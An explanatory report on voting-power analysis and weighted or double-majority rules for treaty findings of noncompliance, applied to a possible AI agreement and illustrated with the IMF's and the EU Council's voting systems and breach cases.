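# Weighted and Concurrent-Majority Voting for Findings of Noncompliance Against AI-Capable States

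## What a finding of noncompliance is and how voting power is measured

Weighted voting and concurrent-majority voting let treaty members decide questions without giving every state the same say. Under weighted voting, some members cast more votes than others. Under concurrent-majority voting, a proposal must win a majority in each of several named groups of members. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, traces weighted voting to the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, established in 1804, which weighted its members' votes when it chose a chief inspector. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would bind the few states that can build or host the most advanced AI (the capable states, though who counts as one depends on the criterion) together with many that cannot, and its members would need a rule for deciding whether one of them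 had broken it.

A finding of noncompliance is a formal decision by a treaty body that a member has broken its obligations. Inspectors may already have reported the facts, and all the members may believe them, but the finding adds legal consequences. It opens the way to sanctions, loss of privileges under the treaty, or referral to another body. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council. Some treaties leave findings to judges or appointed experts. Under others the members vote, and the accused state and its allies may be among the voters.

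A member is in good standing until the body finds it noncompliant, and it stays in good standing if the proposed finding fails, regardless of what the inspectors reported. The accusers therefore need enough votes to pass the proposal, while the accused needs only enough to stop it. For a state that fears a finding, the power to block matters far more than the power to pass. A blocking coalition is a set of members whose opposition is enough to stop a proposal, and a member that can block alone has a veto.

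Drafters can reverse this default. Under the dispute rules of the World Trade Organization, a panel's ruling takes effect unless the members reject it by consensus or a party appeals. That arrangement is unusual. In an ordinary vote, raising the threshold (the share of votes a proposal needs to pass) helps whoever prefers no finding. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, a commentary on public spending votes, argues that a supermajority rule privileges one outcome and that the privilege needs a justification. Here there is an obvious one, because sanctioning an innocent state is a serious wrong. It is harder to justify giving some states a larger privilege than others.

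### Three families of rule

One vote per state remains the usual arrangement. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that, of 266 organisations in the period after the Second World War, about 45 per cent decided by majority, 35 per cent by unanimity and 20 per cent by weighted votes. Its author calls this literature review rough, and it drew heavily on conversations with language models.

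In a weighted vote, members cast different numbers of votes, set by a measure such as money, population or computing power. Votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) roughly follow the size of each member's economy. The most important decisions there need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, which holds more than 15 per cent, can block them alone.

Under a double majority, a proposal must meet two thresholds in the same vote. For much of its business, the Council of the European Union needs the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the Union's population.

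A concurrent majority is a majority inside each of several named groups. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, divides its members into chambers by their interest in the minerals. A single chamber can block a proposal that most members favour.

A double majority counts the whole membership twice, by a different measure each time, whereas a concurrent majority counts votes within separate groups. The size of a group then matters a great deal. Suppose a treaty required a majority among the capable states for any finding. If there were two capable states, a majority would mean both, and each could veto findings against itself. If there were three, the accused state would need the support of one of the other two to block a finding.

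In *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007), the Bretton Woods Project proposed a double majority for the IMF, of states and of weighted votes. It argued that this would strengthen developing countries while still letting the holders of most votes press their interests. Bräuninger defends separate chambers for bodies with visible and lasting conflicts of interest, where a single vote of the whole membership may settle nothing because the losing group will not accept the result.

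### Why states accept unequal votes

International law starts from the equality of states, and the United Nations Charter names sovereign equality as its basis. The principled and practical arguments for departing from equality support different voting weights. The principled argument is that if human beings are equal, a populous state should count for more than a small one. Zamora observes that this cannot explain why, of two states with similar populations, the richer or stronger should have more votes. He offers a practical explanation, that governments came to see that international bodies did not function without such distinctions.

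In 1966 developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to set up a Capital Development Fund that they would control. Developed countries withheld their money, partly because of the voting structure, and the fund failed. *Reconciling power and equality* (2000) argues more generally that larger states with too few votes may take part less, or use their influence behind the scenes to undo what the group decided. Its example is the Kassebaum Amendment of 1985, by which the US Congress cut American payments to the UN until the UN adopted weighted voting on its budget.

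Strong states have influence even without a formal weighting rule. Zamora quotes a 1954 account of "invisible weighting", the influence that states with the major interest have under any voting arrangement. On that view, a weighted vote mostly formalises what would happen anyway. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli use a formal model to make a related point. Since nobody can force a sovereign state to follow a collective decision, a voting system has to be one that members will keep obeying voluntarily, which helps to explain why so many organisations keep unanimity.

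The practical argument applies only partly to findings. It was made largely about bodies that lend money, where a contributor can fairly ask for a say in how others spend it, whereas a finding does not spend anyone's contribution. The threat to stay out or leave still applies with some force, because an AI agreement without the capable states would restrain very little.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, frame the choice of threshold as a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. A higher threshold raises decision costs because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs because a majority can override fewer states. For findings of noncompliance, high decision costs mean that the body misses some breaches, and high exploitation costs mean that it finds against states that kept the rules but have many enemies. In ordinary business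 any member may be in the minority next time, so all members have some reason to accept higher decision costs in return for protection. In a vote on a finding, the threshold protects the accused state, and when votes are unequal, how much protection each member can expect depends on its voting weight.

Posner and Sykes think that every major voting system is unsatisfactory, and they blame the difficulty of the design problem more than the selfishness of great powers. They propose quadratic voting, in which a member pays the square of the number of votes it buys. Members that care more can buy more votes, but each additional vote costs more. They concede that the system may be too unusual to adopt soon. It also seems poorly suited to findings of noncompliance, because the accused member will nearly always care most about the result.

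### Votes and voting power

The number of votes a member holds is a poor guide to how much protection it has, because voting power, meaning how often a member's vote decides the outcome, can differ greatly from the member's share of votes. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) identifies a 1946 paper by L. S. Penrose as the first properly scientific study of voting power. Penrose measured a member's power by the probability that its vote would be decisive if all the others voted at random.

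In a body with three members, A, B and C, which hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, a decision needs 51 votes to pass. A coalition is any set of members that votes yes. Of the eight possible coalitions, counting the empty one, three win: A with B (99 votes), A with C (51) and all three together (100). The other five lose, including B with C, which has exactly 50. B has nearly as many votes as A and far more than C, but B and C can each win only with A.

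A swing is a winning coalition that would lose if one given member left it. A has three swings, because nothing passes without A. B has one. The coalition of A and B fails if B leaves, but the coalition of all three survives B's departure, since A and C still hold 51. C also has one, in the coalition of A and C. There are five swings in all. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who arrived at it in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work, is a member's share of them:

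Banzhaf index of member i = swings of i ÷ swings of all members added together

That gives A 60 per cent, B 20 per cent and C 20 per cent. Forty-nine votes are worth no more than one.

The Shapley-Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, counts orders of voting instead. Imagine that members declare for the proposal one after another, and credit the member whose votes bring the total up to the threshold:

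Shapley-Shubik index of member i = orders in which i casts the deciding vote ÷ n!

Here n is the number of members, and n! (n factorial) is the number of orders in which they can line up, which for three members is 6. B casts the deciding vote only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. A casts it in the other four orders, so the shares are 4/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/6 for C. Adding up each member's swings gives the same shares if each swing in a coalition of s members has the weight (s − 1)!(n − s)! ÷ n!. A's two swings in coalitions of two count 1/6 each and its swing in the full coalition counts 2/6, for a total of 4/6.

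The two indices give similar values in this case, but they measure different things. Felsenthal and Machover read the Shapley-Shubik index as an estimate of the share of a fixed prize that a member can expect when the winners divide it, and the Banzhaf index as a relative measure of influence over whether a proposal passes. The sociologist James Coleman argued in 1971 that a collective body usually has to decide whether to take an action, and that the results of the action are not spoils for the winners to divide. A finding of noncompliance fits his description. States may trade favours over their votes, but the finding is either made or not, and it also binds or endangers the states that voted against it.

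Coleman also split influence into two parts, and for findings his split is the most useful tool of all:

Power to prevent action = swings of i ÷ number of winning coalitions

Power to initiate action = swings of i ÷ number of losing coalitions

With three winning and five losing coalitions, the whole example comes out as follows.

| Member | Votes | Swings | Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
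|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3 | 60% | 4/6 | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| B | 49 | 1 | 20% | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 20% | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

A's power to prevent is 1, meaning it has a veto. Its power to initiate is lower because it cannot pass anything alone.

Lowering the threshold by one vote, to 50, leaves the Banzhaf shares at 60, 20 and 20. But A can now pass a proposal with its own 50 votes, and B and C together can pass one against it, so A's power to initiate is 1 and its power to prevent is 3/5. (A threshold of exactly half is a bad rule for other reasons, as a proposal and its opposite could both pass.) The Banzhaf index doesn't distinguish the two rules, though the difference would matter greatly to a state that expected to be accused. Raising the threshold to 52 instead would make C's vote irrelevant and give B a veto as strong as A's.

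Felsenthal and Machover also warn that Banzhaf shares can hide differences between rules. Among three members with equal votes, each has a share of one third under both simple majority and unanimity. But each member's power to prevent and power to initiate are both 1/2 under simple majority, while under unanimity they are 1 and 1/7. Leech similarly argues in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* that the 85 per cent rule secures the American veto but limits the power of the United States to have its own policies accepted. This trade-off is bad for a government that mostly wants to act, but excellent for the same government in a vote on its own compliance, when it wants nothing to pass.

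Real organisations have produced results as odd as those of the 50-49-1 body. In the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy held 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each and Luxembourg 1, with a threshold of 12. The other five members all had even weights, so their combined votes could reach 10 or 12 but never 11, and Luxembourg's single vote could not change any outcome. Leech and Leech, in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions*, say one merit of this kind of analysis is that it can identify members whom a weighted rule has in effect disfranchised.

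Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, consider such cases unlikely outside very small bodies. When there are many voters and no single voter or small set of voters dominates, power under random voting is roughly proportional to weight. A large assembly with moderately unequal votes should meet this condition. A body that weighted votes by computing power would not meet it if a few members held most of the world's supply, however many small members also belonged.

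### What the indices leave out

All the figures so far treat every coalition as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin. Gelman and colleagues call this model convenient but unrealistic. For an election with a million voters, it implies a typical margin of about a tenth of a percentage point, and margins in large elections are usually much wider. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote was inversely proportional to the number of voters, whereas random voting predicts that it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Their evidence concerns mass electorates and does not transfer directly to a few dozen governments, but governments don't vote at random either, and if anything they vote in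 more settled groups than citizens do.

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis raised this objection to the use of power indices for the European Union. According to Felsenthal and Machover, they argued that the indices rest on unrealistic assumptions about how members behave and leave out both information about members' actual behavior and the procedure around the vote, such as the European Commission's right to make proposals. The 50-49-1 body shows how much alliances can change a member's power even when the weights stay the same. If C always votes with A, the pair hold 51 votes and can pass anything, so B has no power. If C always votes with B, each side holds 50 votes and can block the other.

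In reply, Felsenthal and Machover agree that the indices do not measure the actual power of known states on a known issue. The indices assess a constitution by measuring the part of each member's power that comes from the voting rule itself, before anyone knows who will want what. They compare this to equality before the law, which is worth having and checking even though it does not make people equally successful. Alliances shift over the life of a treaty, so in the long run nobody knows what each member will want. In the short run, the rule alone serves as a benchmark for seeing what alliances add. On procedure, they answer that long negotiations before a vote are in effect a series of straw polls held with the formal rule in mind.

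*Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends the Banzhaf measure to voters who tend to act as a team. It uses the extended measure to examine how much more united the Republicans in the 2013 US Senate would have had to be to match the Democrats' power to end a debate. If team members vote at random, the extended measure reduces to the ordinary one.

The reply is a good one for a body whose agenda nobody can foresee. It is weaker for findings under an AI agreement, because the drafters would know roughly which states were capable and which of them were friends. They would also know that the accused will vote no, so its vote need not be treated as a coin toss. In the 50-49-1 body, the other two members can then vote in four ways. When A is the accused, none of the four produces a finding. When B or C is the accused, there is a finding only if the other two both vote yes.

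Barring the accused state from voting does not help by itself. If A is excluded and the threshold stays at 51 of the original 100 votes, B and C have only 50 votes between them, so excluding A blocks a finding just as its opposing vote would. If the treaty resets the threshold to a majority of the remaining 50 votes, B decides the case alone. A treaty therefore has to specify who may vote and which total the threshold is based on. A power index computed on the ordinary rule will not reflect either choice.

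### The entrenchment objection

According to the entrenchment objection, extra votes for powerful states shield the states that a finding is most likely to concern. The objection does not assume bad faith. An AI agreement exists to restrain the most advanced development, and only capable states can commit the breaches that matter most. Weighting votes by capability gives those states more votes, and because a finding fails without enough support, the extra votes are most effective at blocking findings. In the 50-49-1 body, A can break the treaty repeatedly without ever losing a vote, while A and B can condemn C at will. If votes follow computing power, a state that exceeds a cap on it may even gain votes once the weights are updated. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* recounts that Western powers claimed higher voting weights at the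 founding of the IMF to keep control of its decisions. Weak states have usually protected themselves by keeping a right to leave; Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans find exit clauses more common in organisations that decide by weighted or majority vote than in those that require unanimity. But leaving protects a state from an organisation's bad decisions, not from its failure to make a finding, and a small state that leaves is no safer from a dangerous system built next door. Even if capable states would refuse to join on equal terms, a state that joins only on condition that no vote can ever go against it gives the other members little more than its signature.

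## The International Monetary Fund: votes in proportion to economic weight

The International Monetary Fund (the Fund, or IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. In return, its 191 members accept obligations such as supplying accurate economic data. Its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, includes a graded procedure against a member that breaks them. The Fund has weighted its members' votes since the 1940s, so its long record can be used to test the entrenchment objection.

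### How a member gets its votes

Every member has a quota, the sum it commits to the Fund, and most votes come from quotas. The Fund counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, and a member gets one vote for each SDR 100,000. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502 per cent of the total. In April 2025 that came to 1,452 basic votes each (own calculation). Tuvalu had 1,477 votes, only 25 of them from its quota, while the United States had 831,394, almost all from its quota.

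Basic votes, which are equal for all members, used to matter more. Each founding member had 250, a number that stayed fixed while quotas grew, so by April 2009 basic votes were about 2 per cent of the total (own calculation). *The Governance* (2024), by the G-24, the developing countries' group at the Fund, attributes the skew between industrial and developing countries partly to this erosion. Members agreed in 2008 to stop the erosion by keeping basic votes a constant proportion of all votes, as the IMF explained in its paper on that reform. All members' basic votes together are still fewer than Japan's votes.

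The quota formula also dates from 2008. Gross domestic product counts for half, openness to foreign trade and payments for 30 per cent, the variability of a country's receipts and capital flows for 15 per cent, and reserves for 5 per cent. The formula then raises the result to the power 0.95. This compression factor, as Forethought notes, reduces the spread between members. If one country's raw figure is 100 times another's, its calculated quota is about 79 times as large (own calculation). But the formula only guides negotiation, and a quota changes when governments agree to change it.

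According to the IMF's annual report (2025), on 30 April 2025 the United States had 16.49 per cent of the votes, Japan 6.14, China 6.08, Germany 5.31, France and the United Kingdom 4.03 each, and Italy about 3. The higher American figure of 17.43 per cent, found in the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* and elsewhere, matches the country's share of quotas, which leaves out basic votes. The nine largest members hold just over half of all votes. The 27 members of the European Union hold 25.5 per cent, well above the American share, but they sit in nine groups on the Executive Board (own calculations).

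The Executive Board, which runs the Fund from day to day, has 25 Directors. In April 2025, the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia each had their own Director. The other members share Directors in groups called constituencies. A Director must cast all of a group's votes as a single unit, as the IMF Independent Evaluation Office explains. The Dutch-Belgian group, with 5.46 per cent of the votes, therefore outvotes Germany. The three Directors for sub-Saharan Africa represent 45 countries and together hold 4.6 per cent, less than Germany's share.

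Italy, Canada, Brazil, India and Russia each hold more than half of the votes in their constituencies. If these groups settled their positions by weighted vote, their 30 other members could never change the outcome, like Luxembourg in the early European Community. If the Board were considering a finding against Greece, the Director who represents Greece, Italy and four other countries would cast Greece's 25,741 votes on the same side as the group's other 182,129. A small member's votes may therefore be cast against it, which cannot happen to the United States.

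According to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020), the Board typically works by consensus and keeps formal voting to a minimum. Directors still know how many votes each speaker can cast, and Brookings (2016) observes that the rest of the Board can safely ignore some of them.

### Measures against a member in breach

Article XXVI gives the Fund three measures, which it must take in order. It may first declare the member ineligible to use its general resources, which means that the member cannot borrow. If the member persists after a reasonable period, the Fund may suspend its voting rights by 70 per cent of the total voting power. If the member still persists after another reasonable period, the Board of Governors, on which each member has a Governor, may require it to withdraw. Under the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020), withdrawal takes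 a majority of the Governors holding 85 per cent of the total voting power, which makes it a double majority of members and of weighted votes. At every stage the accused member has a right to notice of the complaint and a chance to answer it orally and in writing.

Ineligibility has no special threshold, so the Fund's ordinary rule of a majority of the votes cast applies. The right-hand column below is this report's own calculation from the votes of April 2025, and for ineligibility it assumes that every member votes.

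| Measure | Threshold | Share of all other members' votes needed if the United States opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligibility | Majority of votes cast | 60% |
| Suspension of voting rights | 70% of total votes | 84% |
| Compulsory withdrawal | Majority of Governors, with 85% of total votes | 102% |

The 190 members other than the United States hold 83.5 per cent of the votes. That is more than enough to declare a member ineligible over American opposition and, if they are nearly united, to suspend it, but 1.5 points short of what they need to expel it. None of them alone has a veto at any stage. Japan, China and Germany could together block an expulsion, but no two of them could.

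GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*, like most accounts, treats the 85 per cent rule as an American veto. In a case against the United States, however, it would lose that veto before the vote on expulsion. A member can be expelled only after it has been suspended, and under Schedule L of the Articles, which Justice Canada reprints with the Canadian statute on the Fund, nobody may cast a suspended member's votes and they are excluded from the total. Expelling the United States would then take 85 per cent of the remaining votes, and even Japan and China together, with 14.6 per cent of them, could not block it. The United States would therefore have to defeat the suspension vote, which would take allies holding another 13.5 per cent of the total. Japan, Germany and either France or the United Kingdom would be enough.

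The United States can therefore use its veto to prevent any other member's expulsion, but not its own. To protect itself it must rely on allies, at a stage where blocking takes 30 per cent of the votes. It is still much better protected than any other member, since one with 1 per cent of the votes would need to find another 29 per cent, but it has less protection than most descriptions of its veto suggest.

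A member that disputes the Executive Board's reading of the Articles can take the matter to a committee of Governors, where each committee member has one vote instead of a weighted vote. The committee's decision stands unless the full Board of Governors overturns it with 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States could block an attempt to overturn a ruling but could not overturn one alone. This procedure is relevant to findings of noncompliance because whether a state has broken a treaty often depends on how one reads the obligation.

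### What the voting-power studies found

Dreyer and Schotter's *Power Relationships in the International Monetary Fund* (1980) was an early application of power indices to the Fund. It examined the quota changes of the 1970s and found that a member could lose votes and gain power. For example, suppose the body with 50, 49 and 1 votes changes them to 45, 35 and 20 and keeps the threshold at 51. Any two members can now pass a proposal, so each has a third of the swings. The second member has lost 14 votes, but its Banzhaf index has risen from 20 to 33 per cent.

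Leech's 2002 study covered the full membership as it stood in 1999. Some 180 members can form too many coalitions to list, so he used new algorithms to compute the power indices. He found that the United States, with about 17 per cent of the votes, had considerably more than 17 per cent of the power over ordinary decisions, and that the special thresholds left the Fund as a whole hardly able to act. He advised abandoning the special thresholds, deciding everything by simple majority, and choosing the weights by working backwards from the distribution of power that members wanted. Leech and Leech later returned to the subject and concluded, in their chapter's title, that the reforms of 2008 and 2010 "give little cause for celebration".

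Applying the same random-voting model to the votes of April 2025 helps explain Leech's result (own calculation, approximate, with the other members' combined vote treated as normally distributed). If the 190 members other than the United States vote yes or no at random, they produce 2.1 million yes votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 360,000. A simple majority needs 2.52 million. The American votes decide the outcome whenever the others produce between 1.69 and 2.52 million, which happens about three times in four. Japan's votes decide it about one time in six. Most of the small votes cancel out, so a block larger than the imbalance that usually remains will usually settle the outcome. The United States ends up with about 23 per cent of all swings on 16.5 per cent of the votes, and Japan with about 5.5 per cent on 6.1 per cent.

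| Threshold | Chance that random voting passes a proposal | US power to prevent | US power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 in 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | about 1 in 40 | above 0.99 | about 0.03 |
| 85% | below 1 in 1,000 | 1 | below 0.001 |

A higher threshold also evens out the Banzhaf shares. A coalition that only just reaches 85 per cent cannot lose any member of moderate size, so Japan, China and Germany have nearly as many swings as the United States, about 3 per cent of the total each. Under unanimity, the United States and Tuvalu would have exactly the same share, one in 191. A very high threshold therefore makes members more equal by letting many of them block decisions, while leaving almost none able to get one passed.

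The chances in the table are far too low as forecasts, because governments negotiate before they vote. In December 2023 the Governors approved a quota increase with nearly 93 per cent of the votes, according to Reuters' *IMF governors approve 50% increase in lending resources with no shareholding changes*. In a contested finding, however, the accused state will have spent the preceding months asking friendly governments to vote no.

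The middle row matters most for findings. The United States has no formal veto over suspension, but its power to prevent one is almost complete if the other members vote independently. Only a campaign that united nearly all of them could overcome its opposition.

### Four cases

In January 1948 France, then one of the Fund's five largest members by quota, devalued the franc and opened a free market in dollars alongside the official rate. The Fund had been prepared to accept a devaluation but had objected to the free market, which would leave the franc at inconsistent rates against different currencies. At the time, each member declared a fixed value for its currency, and a member that changed the value over the Fund's objection automatically lost access to the Fund's money unless the Fund decided otherwise. France therefore lost access without a majority voting against it, and it needed a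 majority to regain access. It remained ineligible until 1954. France could bear the penalty because American aid under the Marshall Plan was about to arrive.

Czechoslovakia, the only member the Fund has ever expelled, had about 1.5 per cent of the votes (own calculation). In 1953 it changed the value of its currency without consulting the Fund, and it refused to supply economic data, citing national security. In 1954 the Governors voted to require it to withdraw. Expulsion was easier then than it is today, because the original Articles (reprinted in the U.S. Statutes at Large) required only a majority of the Governors holding a simple majority of the votes. The United States, with a little over a quarter of the votes, would have had no veto.

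In February 2013, when Argentina had less than 1 per cent of the votes, the Executive Board censured it for publishing inaccurate figures on inflation and economic output. It was the first censure in the Fund's history. Under the Board's procedures for bad data, censure comes before a declaration that a member is ineligible to borrow from the Fund. That declaration would have had little immediate effect on Argentina, which had repaid all its loans to the Fund in 2006. The Board lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the statistics.

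On 15 August 1971 President Nixon announced that the United States would no longer exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. The system of fixed exchange rates rested on that promise. Selling gold was only one way for the United States to meet its obligation to keep exchange rates within agreed margins, so the clearer breach came when the dollar moved outside those margins and the United States did nothing to bring it back. The Fund took note of the American action and urged members to cooperate. It adopted no measure against the United States, and as far as the record shows no Director proposed one. By 1973 the major currencies were floating, and in 1978 an amendment to the Articles allowed members to float their currencies.

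Later practice looks similar. Members added suspension of voting rights to Article XXVI in 1992, when several borrowers had fallen far behind on their repayments. The countries that have since lost their votes include Sudan in 1993, Zaire in 1994 and Zimbabwe in 2003. All were poor, and each had well under 1 per cent of the votes.

### What the contrast can prove

The Fund's record fits the pattern that the entrenchment objection predicts. The expelled member and the censured member were both small, and no one proposed action against the largest member. The Fund penalised only one large member, under a clause that required no vote.

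But it is not evidence that the voting rule produced the pattern. In 1971 the United States had a little over a fifth of the votes, and a declaration of ineligibility needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, as it does now. The other members had enough votes to pass one but did not use them, and a rule of one vote per state would probably not have changed their minds. They kept their reserves in dollars, and the Fund could not have worked without American money. Losing the right to borrow was also not much of a threat to the United States, because everyone else wanted to borrow dollars.

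The breaches differed too. Czechoslovakia withheld information that nearly every other member supplied, and Argentina published numbers that its own citizens did not believe. The United States breached the rules of a system that was already failing. Canada had floated its dollar in 1970, and West Germany and the Netherlands had floated their currencies in May 1971. Canada had also floated from 1950 to 1962, in open conflict with its obligations, and the Fund took no measure against it either. Canada is the most useful comparison because it committed the same kind of breach as the United States with only some 3 per cent of the votes. Its treatment suggests that the kind of breach explains much of the leniency toward the United States in 1971, though Canada was also a rich and friendly country. Czechoslovakia was neither, and the Cold War had left it with few friends among the members who voted.

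A better test would compare how the same Board treated two members with similar breaches and similar allies but different voting weights. The Fund's history contains no such pair and could not easily contain one, because a proposal that nobody expects to pass seldom reaches a vote, so the minutes don't record it.

The record does support a weaker but more troubling claim, that a strong member may need no formal protection. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that allies of the United States obtain more favourable IMF programmes than other countries. GZERO Media reports that the Fund scaled back its work on climate and gender after American pressure in 2025, a change that required no vote. If such influence also extends to findings, equal votes would remove only the formal part of a strong member's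 protection. The French case suggests a different remedy, which is to let a finding stand unless members reject it, as the World Trade Organization does with its panels' rulings. This works when the breach is a plain fact, such as a changed exchange rate. It would not have worked against Argentina, where the quality of the data was in dispute.

### How slowly the weights change

The Fund has to adjust its members' votes as their economies grow at different speeds. Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, the Governors must review quotas at least every five years, and any change needs 85 per cent of the votes. At the founding the threshold was four-fifths and the United States had more than a quarter of the votes. Its present share would not be enough for a veto under the old threshold. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States chose to let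 its share fall, to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, while protecting its veto.

The last change that moved votes appreciably between large members began in October 2010, when the Group of Twenty finance ministers agreed on it in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to the IMF's *Questions and Answers*. The Governors approved it on 15 December 2010. It doubled quotas to about SDR 477 billion, by the IMF's figures, and shifted shares toward the larger emerging economies. Part of the package amended the Articles, which requires the approval of three-fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes, so it could not take effect without the United States. Congress approved it only in December 2015, and the amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, more than five years after the Governors' vote.

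The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2009) and its 2015 and 2016 editions show the change. The figures below are percentages of all votes on 30 April of each year.

| Member | 2009 | 2015 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.77 | 16.74 | 16.66 | 16.49 |
| Japan | 6.02 | 6.23 | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| China | 3.66 | 3.81 | 6.14 | 6.08 |
| Germany | 5.88 | 5.81 | 5.37 | 5.31 |
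| France, United Kingdom (each) | 4.86 | 4.29 | 4.07 | 4.03 |

China's share of the votes rose by more than two percentage points in 2016, with much of the gain coming from European members, and has not risen since. The American share hardly changed. According to the Congressional Research Service, China produced 3.6 per cent of world output in 2000 and 17.7 per cent in 2024, and no other member has a larger gap between its share of output and its share of votes. China's dissatisfaction is one widely cited reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016, where it holds 26.4 per cent of the votes.

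The next review, the sixteenth, left quota shares unchanged. In December 2023 the Governors agreed to raise every quota by half, following a plan that the United States backed, and gave members until 15 November 2024 to consent. Many governments need their legislatures' approval to do so. The Executive Board has since extended the deadline four times, by six months each time. The IMF reported these extensions in November 2024, May 2025, November 2025 (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*) and May 2026, and the deadline is now 15 November 2026. IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Fund's annual meetings in October 2026 that his government was still working to secure congressional approval.

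The Governors had also asked the Board to suggest possible approaches to a new quota formula by June 2025. In April 2025 the ministers who steer the Fund agreed instead, in the Diriyah Declaration, that reform should proceed in stages and that the Board should first write principles to guide later discussions. Under the principles that the IMF published in 2026, reviews should be regular and timely, and shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy while "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The steering committee of the IMF (2026) was still using the 2008 formula in its statement of 17 April 2026 on the seventeenth review.

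Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, treat the conclusion of the seventeenth review in 2028 as the first real chance since 2010 to change the shares, and they name American and Japanese reluctance to increase China's role as a main obstacle. In October 2026, Bessent held that any realignment should reflect members' place in the world economy and rest on a new formula. China could endorse the first condition, but a new formula needs agreement among the members that would gain or lose votes by it. Until they agree, the old shares stay in force, including in any vote on a finding.

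## The Council of the European Union: a majority of states and of population

The Council of the European Union adopts EU laws by the votes of ministers from the 27 member governments. Its voting rule depends partly on population. Unlike IMF quotas, the population figures stay up to date, because the Council replaces them each January with the latest ones from the EU's statistical office, and no parliament has to ratify the change. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) contains the figures for 2026. The Council has also voted on breaches by members of very different sizes, so its history allows some comparisons that the Fund's does not.

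### How the rule works

The Council decides most matters by a double majority of 55 per cent of the member states, now 15 of 27, and 65 per cent of the Union's population. About 80 per cent of EU legislation passes this way, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*. These thresholds apply to proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive. A proposal from elsewhere generally needs 72 per cent of the states, or 20, so an accusation has a better chance if the Commission proposes it. An abstention counts as a vote against, so a state friendly to the accused can help it without defending it in public.

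Any thirteen states can block a proposal, whatever their size, and the thirteen smallest hold only 9.6 per cent of the population (own calculation). Four to twelve states can also block a proposal if together they hold more than 35 per cent of the population.

Germany has 83.5 million people, France 68.6 million and Italy 59.6 million. Together they have 211.8 million of the Union's 452.2 million, or 46.8 per cent (own calculation). If they vote against a proposal and everyone else votes for it, the 24 supporters hold 53.2 per cent of the population, short of the 65 per cent threshold. The proposal passes anyway, because the population threshold does not apply when only three states are opposed. If Malta, with 574,000 people, joined the three, the proposal would fail.

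The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* states that the minimum is meant to make it impossible for a very few of the most populous states to prevent a decision. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Is the double majority really double?* describes similar fears that the previous rules would produce a "directorate of large countries". The minimum does not reduce the large states' weight, but it requires them to get other states to join them before they can block a decision.

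The rule that a blocking minority must include at least four states rarely affects whether a coalition can block. On the 2026 figures, no two states hold 35 per cent of the population, and only 20 sets of three do, 18 of which include Germany (own calculation). Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, count 21 such sets on slightly older figures, against at least 67 million blocking coalitions, and leave the minimum out of their calculations as negligible. That is reasonable for a power index, but the three largest governments are much likelier to agree than the members of most other blocking coalitions. Because of the minimum, Germany could not block a finding against itself with the support of only France and Italy.

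An accused state that votes in its own case can block a finding with twelve allies of any size. With fewer, it needs at least three allies, which must together have another 16.5 per cent of the EU's population if the accused is Germany and 34.9 per cent if it is Malta.

### The square-root argument

Penrose, the founder of voting-power measurement, thought that giving states votes in proportion to their populations would not give every citizen an equal say. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011) sets out his argument.

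Suppose that the N voters of a country settle a question by simple majority. One citizen's vote decides the result only if all the others split evenly. If the others vote independently, and each is as likely to vote yes as no, the probability of an even split is about

√(2 ÷ πN)

With a million voters this is about 1 in 1,250, and with a hundred million about 1 in 12,500. A hundredfold increase in voters therefore reduces each citizen's influence only tenfold.

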